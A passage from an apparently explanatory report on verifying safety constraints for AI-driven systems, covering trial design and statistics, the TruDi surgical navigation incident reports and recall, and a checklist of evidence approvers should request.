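300 clean trials support a violation rate below 1%, but only for the change tested. If the tester moved the nerve 2 mm over a minute in all 300, the result doesn't cover a sudden movement of 8 mm. The four sizes, three speeds and two directions in the earlier procedure make 24 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take 7,200 trials. A simulator can run that many, but its results depend on how well it imitates the real system. The team can use it to find the worst combinations and concentrate the physical trials on those.

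The trials also have to be independent. Running each of ten warehouse layouts 30 times gives much less information than running 300 different layouts, because a fault may depend on the layout. A trial counts only if the agent had a real opportunity to break the constraint, so a run in which a robot never goes near the forbidden zone does not count as a test of that zone's boundary.

If a trial fails, the team should fix the fault and start again with new cases. Passing the same 300 cases on a rerun could show only that the team has adjusted the system to them. Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that repeated updates need fresh evidence or a statistical correction if earlier test results influenced them.

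Risks also add up over time. If each of 12 monthly updates carries at most a 1% chance of a violation during its month, the chance of at least one violation in the year is at most 12%, whether or not the risks are independent.

### Why incident reports are not enough

Reports from real use include conditions no tester thought of, but they rarely establish a cause. An example is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021 its maker, Acclarent, announced that it had added machine learning to identify parts of the anatomy and calculate paths between points the surgeon chooses.

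*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a February Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News, counted eight reports to the FDA in the roughly three years before the change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury, and at least 100 since. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about where an instrument was.

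Two patients who had strokes are suing, and Acclarent denies their allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury.

Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but they don't include the number of operations surgeons performed. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation may hardly have changed. The FDA also warns that reports often lack detail, that several can describe the same event, and that they can't establish blame by themselves. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether adding AI made the system more dangerous.

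An entry in a second database doesn't necessarily add evidence. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026) covers one of the strokes, but the only incident report it lists is the Reuters article.

A recall is firmer evidence of a fault. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records that one software version showed the tips of certain curettes (scraping tools) in the wrong place. The recall covered 141 units, and the FDA attributed the fault to a "software design change". Acclarent told hospitals not to use those curettes with the system until they had installed a new version.

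But the recall doesn't mention AI or say that the fault injured anyone. It concerns a scraping tool, while the two lawsuits concern operations in which the surgeon used a balloon to widen the sinus opening.

Neither the incident reports nor the recall establishes that a stale world model caused any injury. The recall describes software that displayed a tool's position wrongly, which can happen even if the scan and registration are perfect. To identify a stale model, an investigator would need to know when the team last registered the patient, what later landmark checks showed, and where the tool's tip was at the moment of injury, both on screen and in the patient.

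The recall suggests that after every software update, the team should touch a known landmark with each type of instrument. A check with only the standard pointer could miss an error that affects only the curette.

### Evidence to ask for before approval

An approver should ask the designer for:

1. A list of the constraint's assumptions, with how each one could change and who or what would notice.
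2. Errors measured near the boundary, on points that the alignment didn't use, with the staff and instruments that will be used in practice.
3. The calculation behind the margin, including the age of the data, the assumed limit on the speed of change and the evidence for that limit.
4. The detection delay for each kind of change, expressed as distance travelled or actions taken, and proof that the margin covers it. If the agent's actions are irreversible and no margin can cover the delay, the designer should show that the system checks the target immediately before each action.
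5. The rules for updating the boundary, including who may loosen it and on what evidence.
6. A fallback for each way the model can fail, with results from trials in which the model was deliberately wrong. If the fallback depends on people, the trials should include many requests at once.
7. Results for each size and speed of change, with the number of independent trials, the violations and the 95% upper limit, not just an overall average.
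8. The false refusal rate, and what happens to people when the system wrongly refuses.
9. The exact versions of the agent, world model, monitor and fallback that the team tested together, and a list of the changes that would cancel the approval.
10. The limits of any guarantee, with results from trials just beyond them.
11. A sample log that shows, for each decision, the proposed action, the world model and its age, the rule applied, the evidence, and what the system finally did.
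12. Every known failure from earlier versions and from incident reports, with a repeatable test for each. Eide and Holt would make confirmed failures a compulsory part of the next certification.
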